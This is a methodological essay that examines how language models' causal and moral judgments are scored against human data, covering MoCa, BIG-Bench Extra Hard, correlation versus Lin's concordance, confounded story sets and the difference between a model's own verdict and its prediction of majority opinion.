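The error figures also depend on how the team obtained the models' probabilities. For completion models, which continue a text, they could read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They could not do this for chat models, so they first tried sampling ten replies to each of a few stories at a high temperature. To their surprise, they got the same reply all ten times, so they used a single reply per story and counted it as certain unless it was "not sure".

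Ten identical replies are good evidence that a model strongly favours one reply to that story, but they don't prove that it always gives that reply. A model that gives the same reply 95% of the time will still produce it ten times in a row about 60% of the time. Results from a few stories are also little evidence about the rest of the 206, particularly those on which a model's replies might vary.

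This convention puts chat models at a disadvantage on mean absolute error. When people split 80 to 20, a chat model that gives the majority answer still has an error of 0.20, while a completion model can return 0.75 and have an error of 0.05. The convention also means that a chat model can match an "ambiguous" label only by answering "not sure". If it never gives that answer, its agreement cannot exceed 68% on the causal stories or 53% on the moral ones, even if it gets every clear case right. A completion model can return a value in the ambiguous range without saying it is unsure.

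GPT-4 and text-davinci-002 have the same causal AUC, 0.61, but GPT-4's error is 0.44 and text-davinci-002's is 0.31. Some of that gap may come only from the scoring. The rest could be real, because some models give an answer a much higher probability than the share of people who chose it. The error for text-davinci-003 was 0.41, even though the team could read its probabilities.

Russo and colleagues later measured a similar effect on everyday moral dilemmas. They ran ten models at temperatures 0 and 1, and all ten were closer to people at temperature 1, by 0.03 to 0.12. Changing only the temperature reduced the gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 0.41 to 0.29.

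Nie and colleagues warn readers not to compare chat models with completion models, but they sometimes do so themselves. For example, they contrast Claude v1, a chat model, with text-davinci-003, a completion model, to argue that similar training can lead to different levels of agreement. That may well be true, but these scores can't establish it.

### Measuring what sways the answers

A model and a population can give the same answers for different reasons. To look for such differences, Nie and colleagues borrowed a technique from conjoint analysis, a survey method that marketing firms use to find out which product features matter to buyers. The technique estimates the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which in MoCa is the average change in the chance of a "Yes" answer when one feature of the stories changes.

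*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) gives the general definition. Adapted to stories with a feature that is either present or absent, it is:

AMCE = Σ_b π(b) · [Y(1, b) − Y(0, b)]

Here *b* is a combination of all the other features, and π(b) is how common that combination is. Y(1, b) is the share of "Yes" answers when the feature of interest is present alongside *b*, and Y(0, b) is the share when it is absent. The formula averages the difference made by changing one feature while holding the others fixed, over all the settings of the others.

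Researchers rarely have every combination, so they usually estimate the AMCE with a much simpler calculation:

estimate = (average "Yes" share with the feature) − (average "Yes" share without it)

If the feature varies independently of the others, the two groups of stories have the same mix of other features. Those features then add the same amount to both averages and cancel out in the subtraction. For a model, the probability it gives to "Yes" replaces the share of people who answered "Yes".

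Take four invented stories about a bad outcome:

| Story | Event | Behaviour | People's "Yes" share | Model's "Yes" probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Abnormal | Action | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 2 | Abnormal | Omission | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 3 | Normal | Action | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 4 | Normal | Omission | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The effect of abnormality on people is (0.90 + 0.70)/2 − (0.60 + 0.40)/2, or 0.30. For the model it is (0.95 + 0.55)/2 − (0.85 + 0.45)/2, or 0.10. The effect of acting instead of failing to act is 0.20 for people and 0.40 for the model. So people's answers depend more on whether the event was abnormal, and the model's depend more on whether somebody did something. Neither majority agreement nor mean absolute error would reveal this difference, since the model gives the majority's answer to all four stories and its mean absolute error is only 0.125.

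In the real data, people were 25 percentage points more likely to answer "Yes" when the event was abnormal. The effect was larger for text-davinci-003, while Alpaca-7B and two small OpenAI models showed no effect.

People are more inclined to call something a cause if it breaks a rule ("no running in the hallway") than if it only departs from what usually happens ("David usually comes home around six"). GPT-4 and Claude v1 had the same tendency, but text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo strongly tended the other way. On the causal stories, text-davinci-003 had the best AUC of any model and the second-best agreement, so a researcher who looked only at those scores would have missed the reversal.

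On the moral stories, people were more accepting of a harmful act when the protagonist also benefited from it, usually by surviving. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and text-davinci-003 were more accepting when only others benefited. Nie and colleagues suggest that this disagreement may be desirable, since a model has no life to save.

Failing to notice the relevant details does not seem to explain all of the models' disagreements with people. When the team showed text-davinci-002 a passage from a story, along with some worked examples, it named the right attribute for 85.5% of the causal passages and 70.9% of the moral ones. Always naming the most common attribute would have scored 68.2% and 55.4%. The team also asked four models to each explain 20 of their answers that differed from people's. The small model text-curie-001 got the facts of the story wrong in 11 of its explanations, and GPT-4 in none.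 GPT-4's disagreements therefore did not seem to come from misreading, though a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

Treating a chat model's single reply as certain can also exaggerate the effect of a feature in a story. If a model's true probabilities are 0.55 with the feature and 0.45 without it, the effect is 10 percentage points, but scoring its replies as 1 and 0 raises the effect to 100 points. Nie and colleagues report that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1 were much more willing than the other models to permit harm that would have happened anyway. All three are chat models scored this way, so the scoring may have exaggerated the difference.

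### Stories that nobody randomized

The simple calculation of the AMCE works if features vary independently, which a conjoint experiment ensures by assigning them at random. MoCa's stories come from papers with their own designs, so their features were not assigned at random. Nie and colleagues argue that features should be close to random across so many papers on different theories, but they acknowledge that their selection may have biased the estimates.

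The bias can be large. Suppose a collection contains three copies each of invented stories 1 and 4, but only one each of stories 2 and 3. Abnormal events now mostly go with actions, and normal events with omissions. The estimated effect of abnormality rises from 0.30 to 0.40 for people and from 0.10 to 0.30 for the model, because it now includes part of the effect of acting.

This bias can distort a comparison between people and models even though both answer the same stories. It cancels out only if both give the same weight to the feature that got mixed in. In the example they give it different weights, and the apparent gap between people and the model shrinks from 0.20 to 0.10.

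Matched pairs of stories partly remedy this. For the causal part, the team tried to choose pairs from the same experiment in which a small change to the text had significantly shifted people's judgments, so most other things stay the same within a pair. However, the published estimate averages over all stories with a given attribute instead of comparing the two stories in each pair, so stories from unrelated experiments still affect it. Calculating the difference within each pair and then averaging those differences would make better use of the design.

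Even a matched pair of stories can differ in more than one way. MoCa includes two versions of Christensen and colleagues' dilemma about a burning building, which had average ratings of 3.4 and 5.3 in the original experiment. In one version, the protagonist uses physical force and the harm is a means to the rescue, while in the other there is no such force and the harm is a side effect. Because both factors change together, this pair can't show which one caused the difference in ratings.

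Choosing pairs because people's judgments shifted also makes people look more sensitive to the chosen features than they would be in an ordinary set of stories. Collecting 25 new answers per story removes the exaggeration due to chance in the original experiments, but not the exaggeration due to leaving out stories where the feature had little effect. The 25-point shift for abnormal events is therefore best read as a fact about these stories.

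Some features also have very uneven coverage. The annotated passages on normality divide almost equally between normal and abnormal events, but about 87% of the 67 passages on timing have the same attribute, so the estimate for early versus late events depends on a handful of stories. Nie and colleagues calculate confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the data and treat an effect as inconclusive if its interval includes zero. This guards against drawing firm conclusions from small samples, but the resampled data tend to have the same imbalance as the original.

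An average can also hide that a feature matters more in some stories than in others. In one experiment that supplied stories to MoCa, making an event abnormal raised its average causal rating by 2.24 points when the outcome required both events, but by only 0.93 when either event alone was enough. The team's code has an option to estimate the two cases separately.

Conjoint analysis also assumes that earlier questions don't affect later answers. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) warns that they may, because respondents can learn as they go. This could have happened in MoCa, where each respondent read five or six stories, but it is probably a less serious problem than the lack of randomization.

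### Later models

The Moral Machine, a 2018 experiment on whom a self-driving car should spare, avoids that weakness because its software generates the dilemmas at random. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) compares the AMCEs of many models with those of people on nine features, using the Euclidean distance:

distance = √[Σ (model's AMCE − people's AMCE)²]

The January 2024 version of GPT-4 came closest to people, at 0.6, which corresponds to a typical gap of 0.20 per feature. Most of the newer GPT-4o and o1 models were further away, at 0.9 to 1.0. Newer or generally more capable models do not necessarily have more human-like weights. Within the Llama family, however, models with 70 billion parameters were closer to people than those with 1 to 8 billion.

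Newer results on MoCa are scarce. No one can now repeat the 2023 tests in full, because Anthropic has withdrawn Claude v1. Zhang and colleagues drew on MoCa's annotations to build HCR-Bench but tested their models on the BIG-Bench Hard stories. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* did test a later model on MoCa's causal stories, and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 45% of the causal judgment questions correctly. The two-point gap between this score and GPT-4's 43.1% is well within the margin of error for a set this small, and the later test also left out two of the stories.

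## BIG-Bench Extra Hard and asking a model what most people would say

Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 45% and GPT-4 scored 43.1%, but the researchers asked them different questions. Nie and colleagues asked GPT-4 for its own verdict on each story, while the Google DeepMind team that built *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* asked Gemini to predict what most people would say.

### Turning 25 votes into a label

BIG-Bench Extra Hard, released in 2025, replaces each of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard with a harder one that tests a similar skill. Its causal judgment task uses 142 of MoCa's 144 causal stories and the human votes on them. The model has to give the answer most people would give, or "Ambiguous" if people would split about evenly. The older task asked how a typical person would answer and didn't let the model reply that people would disagree. In the new task, the correct answer is "Yes" for 48 stories,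 "No" for 49 and "Ambiguous" for 45.

One story is labeled differently in the two benchmarks. Billy and Suzy both arrive in a room with a motion detector, the detector goes off, and the question is whether Billy caused it to go off. The label used to be "Yes" and is now "Ambiguous". Of MoCa's 25 respondents, 15 said "Yes" and 10 said "No".

Both labels fit these votes. The old label required only a majority, and 15 of the 25 votes were "Yes." That is exactly 60%, the upper limit of the ambiguous range, so with one more "Yes" the old label would still apply.

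Twenty-five votes also leave a lot of doubt about the wider population. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate an interval for a proportion, gives the 95% interval as

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is 0.60, n is 25 and z is 1.96. The result runs from about 41% to 77%. The population could be almost evenly divided, or more than three to one in favour of "Yes". The new label is better than the old one because it reflects the ten people who disagreed, but a model that answers "Yes" may still be right about the population.

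### The scores

Of the causal task's 200 questions, only the 142 from MoCa require predicting what most people would say. The other 58 are about whether an event was necessary or sufficient for the outcome, which a reader can work out from the story alone.

Random guessing scores 38.0%, roughly as expected when 142 questions have three options and the rest have two. The best model in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* scored 54.5%, and models trained to reason at length did essentially no better than GPT-4o, which answers without first doing so.

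A total of 54.5% means 109 correct answers. A model that got all 58 questions on necessary and sufficient causes right could reach that total with only 51 correct predictions out of 142 (36%), which is barely better than guessing. The total alone therefore doesn't show how well a model predicts people's answers.

The team scored the two parts separately for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model correctly answered 71% of the questions on necessary and sufficient causes, but only 45% of those asking what most people would say. It was wrong on 44 of the 45 ambiguous stories. Since 45% of the 142 stories is about 64, it must have been right on about 63 of the 97 clear ones, or 65%. Always answering "No" would have been correct for 49 of them. Gemini often predicted the majority's answer, but it almost never identified the stories on which people were divided. A model that never answers "Ambiguous" cannot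 score above 77.5% on the whole task.

Few scores from 2026 are available. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists these from May 2026:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.3% |
| Olmo3.1-32B-Instruct | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned with a method called UNICO | 55.2% |

With 200 questions, the margin of error is about seven points either way, so the top score is no real improvement on the 54.5% from 2025. These models are all fairly small, though. Google's Gemma 4 31B leads a public leaderboard for *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* with 74.4%, but that score covers the whole benchmark, and the model could still have done poorly on the causal task. Nobody seems to have published a causal score for the strongest models of late 2026.

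### Why a verdict and a prediction can differ

A committed utilitarian may think it right to push the stranger off the bridge and know that most people would disagree. Similarly, somebody who counts every necessary event as a cause will say that Claire and Daniel both crashed the computer, but may expect most people to name only Daniel. A language model could also give one answer as its own judgment and another as its prediction of what most people would say. It may even have an advantage in predicting, because psychologists have published a great deal about how people respond to such stories.

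"Not sure" and "Ambiguous" also mean different things. Nie and colleagues counted a chat model's "not sure" as a match when a story divided people. But a person can be certain both that Billy broke the merry-go-round horse and that others will disagree, or be undecided and still expect nearly everyone else to say "Yes".

A model's doubt about its own answer is still some guide to how much people disagree. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked three GPT models to rate moral scenarios. The models also rated, from 1 to 7, how confident they were and how much people's answers would vary. GPT-5 was less confident where human ratings were more spread out (a correlation of −0.44), but its estimates of how much people would vary tracked that spread slightly better (0.49). The difference was larger for GPT-3.5, with correlations of −0.22 and 0.44. A researcher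 who wants to know whether a model expects people to disagree should therefore ask it directly.

Even then, the model may not make a prediction. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* includes a sample reply from Gemini to the motion-detector story. The reply is an argument about the facts of the case and contains no estimate of how people would vote.

Arguing about the facts can be a reasonable way to predict the majority's answer when most people think about a story in the same way, because one's own answer is then a good guide to theirs. It fails when people think about the story differently, as they probably do for many of the ambiguous stories. One reply is weak evidence, but Gemini's errors are what we would expect if it had mostly given its own verdict and presented it as the majority's.

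### One label, a percentage or many answers

A single label is a crude way to record a prediction. Suppose one model predicts that 62% of people will say Billy set off the detector, another predicts 41%, and the actual figure is 60%. The first model is off by only 2 percentage points, but it has to answer "Yes" and is marked wrong, while the second is off by 19 points, answers "Ambiguous" and is marked right.

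Asking for one label can also discourage the answer "Ambiguous". Suppose a forecaster's best estimate is an even split, but the true share is equally likely to be anything from 10% to 90%. The share has a 25% chance of lying between 40% and 60%, a 37.5% chance of lying above that range, and a 37.5% chance of lying below it. The forecaster will therefore score better on average by answering "Yes" or "No". Some of Gemini's errors on ambiguous stories could come from such guessing, although nothing in the results shows that they do.

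A stated percentage, such as "62% Yes", avoids both problems. The researcher can score it by its distance from the human share and still convert it into a label later, but can't recover a percentage from a label alone.

Meister and colleagues tested three ways of getting models to predict how particular groups, such as Democrats or women, would answer survey questions about politics, cultural values and books. They measured error as total variation, the share of answers that would have to change for the predicted and actual distributions to match. GPT-4's error was 0.229 when it stated percentages and 0.278 when it wrote out a string of 30 answers. When the researchers used its token probabilities instead, the error was 0.550, much worse than the 0.363 from giving every option an equal share.

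Some of the string's error is unavoidable, because even 30 random draws from the true human distribution would be off by 0.115 on average. The token probabilities have a more basic problem. Meister and colleagues told the model how likely a biased coin was to land heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The token probabilities were often far from the figure in the prompt, while stated percentages and strings of 30 flips came much closer. Inaccurate token probabilities are therefore not good evidence that a model lacks the relevant information.

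Partly because of these results, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* uses stated percentages throughout. In a related technique, verbalized sampling, the model writes several possible answers and gives a probability for each.

Huang and colleagues compared two methods on nine behavioural tasks. They asked models to describe the distribution of people's answers in percentages, and they also sampled the models' own answers one at a time. Most general-purpose models came closer to people when they described the distribution, while models trained specifically on human behaviour tended to come closer when sampled. One of the latter, Centaur-70B, ranked second when sampled and last when describing the distribution. Apparently, training a model to answer as participants do doesn't always teach it to describe the distribution of their answers.

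### Moral scenarios with both questions

The study by Dillion and colleagues comes closest to testing both questions on the same material. They collected ratings of 144 moral scenarios from 727 people in the United States, on a scale from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). They then asked four models for their own rating of each scenario 500 times and treated the replies as 500 simulated participants. In separate prompts, the models estimated what share of people would choose each of the nine ratings, or estimated the mean and standard deviation of people's ratings. The researchers turned each mean and standard deviation into a bell-shaped distribution cut off at the ends of the scale.

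The table gives the total variation between each result and the human ratings, so lower is better.

| Model | Own rating, sampled 500 times | Stated percentages | Stated mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.37 |

Asking GPT-5 about people instead of asking for its own rating halved its error. But the prompts in the first two columns also differ in how they produce a distribution. The prompt for the model's own rating relies on sampling, while the prompt about people has the model state a distribution, so the table can't show how much each difference contributed. A single person asked for a rating 500 times would presumably also give a much narrower range of answers than a population does.

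A second part of the study helps separate the two differences. Dillion and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B 36 questions about family values from an international survey. This time, the sampling prompt told the model to answer as one randomly selected participant, so both methods asked about people. Against the pooled answers from 32 countries, GPT-4.1's error was 0.52 with sampling and 0.13 with stated percentages. Llama's errors were 0.55 and 0.24. Stating a distribution can therefore reduce error a great deal even when neither method asks for the model's own view.

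The advantage of stated percentages also depends on the measure. On the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the ratings are, GPT-5 still did much better with stated percentages than with sampling (0.61 against 1.10), but GPT-3.5 (1.61 against 1.43) and Qwen (1.92 against 1.16) did worse. Qwen also gave usable percentages for only 81 of the 144 scenarios.

These difficulties may matter less for causal stories, where a yes/no question needs only one number rather than nine percentages that add up to 100.

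### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have asked the same model for both its own verdict and a prediction of most people's answers on the same causal or blame vignettes. Two GPT-4 results come fairly close: it scored 62.5% when Zhang and colleagues asked how a typical person would answer the BIG-bench causation questions, and 43.1% when Nie and colleagues asked for its own verdict on MoCa's causal stories. However, the two sets of stories only partly overlap, and the first test had two possible labels while the second had three. The 19-point gap is therefore almost no evidence of how verdicts and predictions differ.

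Dillion and colleagues had models give their own rating and estimate the human mean in a single reply, but they do not report a comparison of the two answers. The answers also may not be independent, because a model may base its estimate on the rating it has just given.

MoCa already has the data for a proper test. A researcher could ask a model for its own verdict in one conversation and for the percentage of people who would answer "Yes" in another, so that neither answer influences the other, then compare both with the 25 votes. The AMCE would be especially informative because it could show whether a model predicts a human tendency that its own verdicts don't show. For example, abnormal events might raise the model's predicted percentages about as much as they raise people's "Yes" answers but leave its verdicts unchanged.

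### Which question measures human-likeness?

One reason to ask a model for its own verdict is that the participants gave theirs. They read about Billy and said whether he caused the outcome, and they weren't asked to guess what the other 24 respondents would say. A test of whether a model judges as people do should ask it the same question. The model's own verdict also matters more in practice when someone asks it who was to blame for an accident, since correctly predicting what most people would say doesn't help if the model then gives a different verdict.

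A prediction of what most people would say can be factually wrong, so Clausen and colleagues' objection to the word "accuracy" doesn't apply to it. A prediction can also represent disagreement, which a single "Yes" or "No" cannot. Scoring predictions also doesn't penalize a model whose own verdict is a defensible minority view.

However, a model can become less human-like as its predictions improve. Meister and colleagues asked people to estimate how various groups had answered some of the same survey questions. The people's error was 0.250, while GPT-4's was 0.204 when it gave its estimates as percentages. The researchers did not find GPT-4's lower error encouraging, because people are known to predict their political opponents' opinions poorly, and nobody would base a survey on such guesses.

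I would therefore measure human-likeness by the model's own verdict, and use its prediction of what most people would say to measure what it knows about people. A low score on *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* is evidence that a model lacks this knowledge or fails to use it, but a high score would not show whether the model itself thinks that Billy set off the detector.

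## Moral ratings that correlate with human averages and still differ from them

Researchers often compare a model's moral ratings with people's average ratings by correlation. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues did this for 464 short scenarios from five published papers, ranging from saving someone from an oncoming car to stealing a parking space. They first showed 16 other scenarios to text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, which then rated the 464 from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral). Its ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.95.

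Dillion and colleagues called the result "just one anecdote" and thought models would probably never fully replace human participants. But they suggested researchers could use a model to try out half-formed ideas, pilot questions, and check a finding after collecting human data.

Others read more into the correlation. Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023) reported that the model's responses "correlated 95%" with human ones, which sounds like agreement on 95% of the scenarios. In the same article, Kurt Gray, one of the researchers, wondered whether people still need to be asked if GPT gives the same answers. The Canberra Times' *Using AI to shape public policy* took a correlation above 0.93 to mean that human and AI moral evaluations were "almost identical", and recommended ChatGPT as an aid to policy decisions. The philosophers Long and Laskowski replied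 in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* (2024) that human subjects are indispensable in several ways.

### Sixty situations

In *Scientific Reports*, Matthew Grizzard and colleagues tested whether the evaluations are almost identical. They collected ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations from 940 people and compared the averages with ratings from GPT-4o and text-davinci-003, the model from the 2023 paper. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the correlations were again high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. Compared with people, the models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better and bad acts as worse.

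The count of 52 doesn't show how large the differences were. With hundreds of raters, even a small gap can be statistically significant. In their 2026 study of 144 scenarios, Dillion and colleagues split their participants into two random halves 1,000 times and compared the halves' averages. The gap averaged only 0.23 points on the nine-point scale, but it was significantly greater than zero every time. So a model can fail a test of exact equality that a second sample of people would also fail.

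The models' ratings in that study differed more from people's ratings than the two halves' ratings differed from each other, though. The root mean squared error was 1.0 point for GPT-5 and ranged from 0.75 for Qwen-3-32B to 1.4 for GPT-3.5 among the other three models. A root mean squared error is usually somewhat larger than an average gap, but that would not explain a difference this large.

Grizzard and colleagues also found that one model gave only nine different scores to the 60 situations and the other gave 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. Some of this contrast comes from comparing single ratings with averages. One person rating in whole numbers from −4 to 4 could use at most nine scores, while an average over hundreds of people can fall almost anywhere on the scale. The repeated scores are still a problem for anyone who wants to use a single model rating in place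 of a human average, because a model can give the same score to situations that people rate quite differently.

### How a correlation of 1 survives large errors

Take five invented acts, with people's average ratings and the ratings of two models:

| Act | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults a stranger | −2 | −1 | −4 |
| Jumps a queue | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Goes for a walk | 0 | 1 | 0 |
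| Holds a door open | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Returns a lost wallet | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Model A adds one point to every human average, so it rates jumping a queue as morally neutral. Model B doubles every human average, so it gives insulting a stranger the lowest possible rating and can't rate murder any lower. Both models' ratings correlate perfectly with the human averages, because the correlation formula subtracts each rater's average and divides by each rater's spread, which removes both errors.

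Lin's concordance coefficient, named after the statistician Lawrence Lin, keeps both errors in:

ρ_c = 2s_xy / [s_x² + s_y² + (x̄ − ȳ)²]

Here s_x² and s_y² are the variances of the human and the model ratings, s_xy is their covariance, and x̄ and ȳ are the two averages. The human ratings in the table have a variance of 2. For Model A, the variance and the covariance are also 2, but the averages are one point apart:

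ρ_c = (2 × 2) / (2 + 2 + 1²) = 0.80

For Model B, the averages agree, but the variance is 8 and the covariance is 4:

ρ_c = (2 × 4) / (2 + 8 + 0) = 0.80

The coefficient reaches 1 only if the model gives every act exactly the human rating. It can also be read as a comparison with chance. The denominator is the mean squared gap expected if the model's ratings were randomly assigned to the acts, and the coefficient is 1 minus the actual mean squared gap divided by this expected gap. For Model A, this is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8.

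### A stretched scale in real ratings

Published averages show the same pattern as Model B. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 scenarios from the 2023 collection to study what happens when someone rewords them. Here are the average ratings for nine of the scenarios in their original wording:

| What the person did | People | GPT-4o-mini |
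|---|---|---|
| Housed an unwell sister's five children for a year | 3.40 | 3.89 |
| Drove an hour out of the way to take a friend to work | 3.14 | 3.78 |
| Always pays off debts before buying things for themselves | 2.56 | 3.70 |
| Refused a well-paid job at a weapons maker on principle | 2.40 | 3.86 |
| Copied a classmate's answers in a final exam | −2.24 | −3.80 |
| Broke a wounded combatant's hand to get information | −2.30 | −3.94 |
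| Closed the elevator before an elderly neighbor could get in | −2.36 | −3.47 |
| Cut off a local elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Kept his wife from leaving home or seeing others | −3.00 | −3.98 |

GPT-4o-mini's moral ratings have a correlation of 0.99 with the human averages, but they differ from those averages by a mean of 1.1 points and are more extreme in all nine cases. For example, the model rates copying in an exam as almost the worst an act can be.

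The average signed difference barely reflects this. GPT-4o-mini rates the good acts too high and the bad acts too low, so the errors nearly cancel and the average is only −0.28. In the 2026 study, Dillion and colleagues tested whether each model's ratings were higher or lower than people's on average and found no significant bias for GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini or Qwen-3-32B. They suggested that newer models may therefore capture human judgments better than the ones Grizzard tested. That claim is weakened because their test would also find no bias in Model B, which doubles every rating.

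The 2026 results also show that the model with the highest correlation may not have the smallest error. GPT-5 had the highest correlation of the four, at 0.97, but Qwen-3-32B had the smallest error. On the international family-values questions, GPT-4.1's estimates of the pooled averages correlated more strongly with the real averages than Llama 3.3 70B's did (0.68 against 0.52), but Llama's mean squared error was slightly lower (0.23 against 0.25).

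### Why a wide range of acts makes a high correlation easy

The nine acts fall into two groups, good and bad, with none in between. A program that printed 1 for every good act and −1 for every bad one would rate a kept promise the same as a heroic rescue, and cheating the same as torture. Its ratings would still have a correlation of 0.99 with the human averages in the table, the same as GPT-4o-mini's.

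Within each group, the correlations between GPT-4o-mini's ratings and people's are much lower, at 0.48 across the five bad acts and 0.37 across the four good ones. With so few acts, both figures could easily be chance, but they show that the 0.99 came almost entirely from separating good acts from bad. Lin's coefficient has the same weakness. It is 0.94 for all nine acts, despite the stretched scale, but 0.03 for the five bad ones.

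The general relationship is simple if a model's ratings equal the human averages plus random errors:

r = σ / √(σ² + ε²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the human averages across scenarios and ε is that of the errors. In the nine-act table, σ is about 2.7. If ε is 1 point, the correlation is 0.94. If a researcher keeps only offenses of similar severity, so that σ falls to 0.5, the same model with the same errors has a correlation of 0.45.

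A set of scenarios that runs from kindness to murder mainly tests whether a model rates kindness as good and murder as bad. Dillion and colleagues partly acknowledged this in 2023. They thought moral scenarios might be especially easy for models because judgments depend so heavily on obvious features, such as an intentional agent, damage and a vulnerable victim. They also objected to earlier work that had reduced moral ratings to "immoral or not", since most people consider both lying and murder immoral but murder much worse. But a correlation over the whole scale hardly tests whether a model makes such distinctions among immoral acts.

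The same paper describes two disagreements that are not visible in the 0.95 correlation. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not. GPT-3.5 also judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. Both cases involve competing intuitions (loyalty against sportsmanship, and harm against the protection of comrades), and psychologists would be most interested in human judgments in such cases.

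A fairer test would compare acts within a narrow range of severity. Human averages in such a range are close together, and random error can easily change their order, so the test would need many human raters. Exam cheating and breaking a combatant's hand differ by 0.06 points in the table, so it would be unreasonable to mark a model down for reversing them. The correlation between two random halves of the human sample, calculated on the same range, would show how high a score the model could reasonably achieve.

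### Several people in one story

Another way to rule out easy contrasts is to ask about several people involved in the same outcome. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark of 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame, in English and Chinese. In one story, a general orders an artillery strike and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The general doesn't know that workers are cleaning inside one of them. The platoon leader knows but orders a strike on that building anyway, and a soldier who also knows is last in the chain of command. The strike injures the workers. For each of the three, the model rates how responsible they are and, in a separate question, how much blame they deserve, choosing from "high", "medium", "low" and "no".

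About 63% of the questions come from constructed stories like this one. The rest come from Reddit posts in which users described a conflict and asked whether they had behaved badly. The researchers condensed these posts into short stories with one target person each.

The human standard is narrower than in the studies above. Two social psychologists answered every question, and Yu and colleagues kept the 87% on which both chose the same level. A high score therefore means agreement with two experts on cases they found clear, and the benchmark does not measure how a population would divide.

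The researchers score the answers in two ways. Exact agreement is the percentage of questions on which the model chooses the same level as the experts. The ranking score, which applies only to the constructed stories, is the rank correlation between the model's and the experts' orderings of the people in a story, averaged over stories. If the experts answer "low" for the general, "high" for the platoon leader and "medium" for the soldier, a model that answers "no", "medium" and "low" gets every level wrong but ranks the three people perfectly.

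Yu and colleagues tested 32 models with four prompts each. The table also includes the score a program would get by answering "high" to every question, calculated from the number of questions with each label.

| | Responsibility | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement, average of 32 models | 43.1% | 39.8% |
| Exact agreement, best model | 56.9% (GPT-5-mini) | 60.0% (Grok-4.3) |
| Exact agreement, always answering "high" | 42.7% | 31.5% |
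| Ranking score, average of 32 models | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Ranking score, best model | 0.59 (Step-3.7-flash) | 0.70 (Grok-4.3) |

On average, the models agree exactly with the experts more often on responsibility than on blame, but they rank people better on blame. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of choosing a precise level of blame, which requires finer judgments of moral severity and excuses. A model may rank people by blame in the same order as the experts and still differ from them on how much blame each person deserves.

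That may be part of it, but the label frequencies suggest a simpler explanation. "High" is the right answer to 43% of the responsibility questions and to only 32% of the blame questions, so exact agreement is easier to reach on responsibility without any understanding of the story. Compared with a program that always answers "high", the average model gains less than half a point on responsibility and about eight points on blame. Seen this way, both scores indicate that models do better on blame. (Several very small models pull the averages down, and the best models beat the constant answer comfortably on both tasks.)

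Exact agreement can also change a lot while the ranking score barely changes. Gemma3-1B, a very small model, matched the experts on 16% of the responsibility questions when it answered directly and on 39% when it reasoned step by step first, but its ranking score only rose from 0.07 to 0.11. The longer prompt evidently did little to help it judge who was more responsible, and probably just led it to choose more common levels.

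Two stronger models show the same pattern. GPT-oss-120B and Step-3.7-flash rank people by blame about equally well (0.62 and 0.65), but Step-3.7-flash matches the experts' level on 58% of the questions and GPT-oss-120B on only 49%. Much of the gap between them therefore seems to come from how they use the four levels, which a ranking score can't measure.

The best ranking score, 0.70, is well below the 0.95 that a much older model reached on the 464 scenarios. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because having only two or three people per story and four rating levels produces many ties and few possible scores for each story. But a drop is expected when everyone in a story is connected to the same harm and identifying the harm as bad does not raise a model's score.

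### When the order is enough

For some purposes, a researcher needs only the order of the ratings. Someone designing an experiment may want ten mild offenses and ten severe ones, and a model whose ratings correlate with people's at 0.95 can sort a few hundred candidates before any participant sees them. For this use, it doesn't matter that the model rates the severe offenses −3.9 and people would rate them −2.9.

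A model can also help find badly written items. In the 2026 study by Dillion and colleagues, participants rated how confusing 204 scenarios were, and the models estimated those ratings. The correlation between estimates and ratings was 0.31 for GPT-3.5 and 0.81 for GPT-5. If a researcher uses such estimates to decide which items to rewrite, a few wrong estimates do little harm, because participants will still rate the final versions.

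Ranking acts in the same order as people do is not enough if an experiment needs two acts that people consider equally bad. A model that uses nine different scores for 60 situations will give many pairs the same score, and people will rate a good number of those pairs differently.

Rescaling can repair a shifted or stretched scale. The researcher collects human ratings for some of the scenarios, fits a straight line that converts the model's ratings into human ones, and applies it to the others. For the nine acts above, the best-fitting line is

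human rating ≈ 0.16 + 0.71 × model rating

which turns the model's −3.9 into about −2.6. The average gap falls from 1.1 points to 0.32. This is a large improvement, although it flatters the method, because the line was fitted to the same nine acts on which it is judged.

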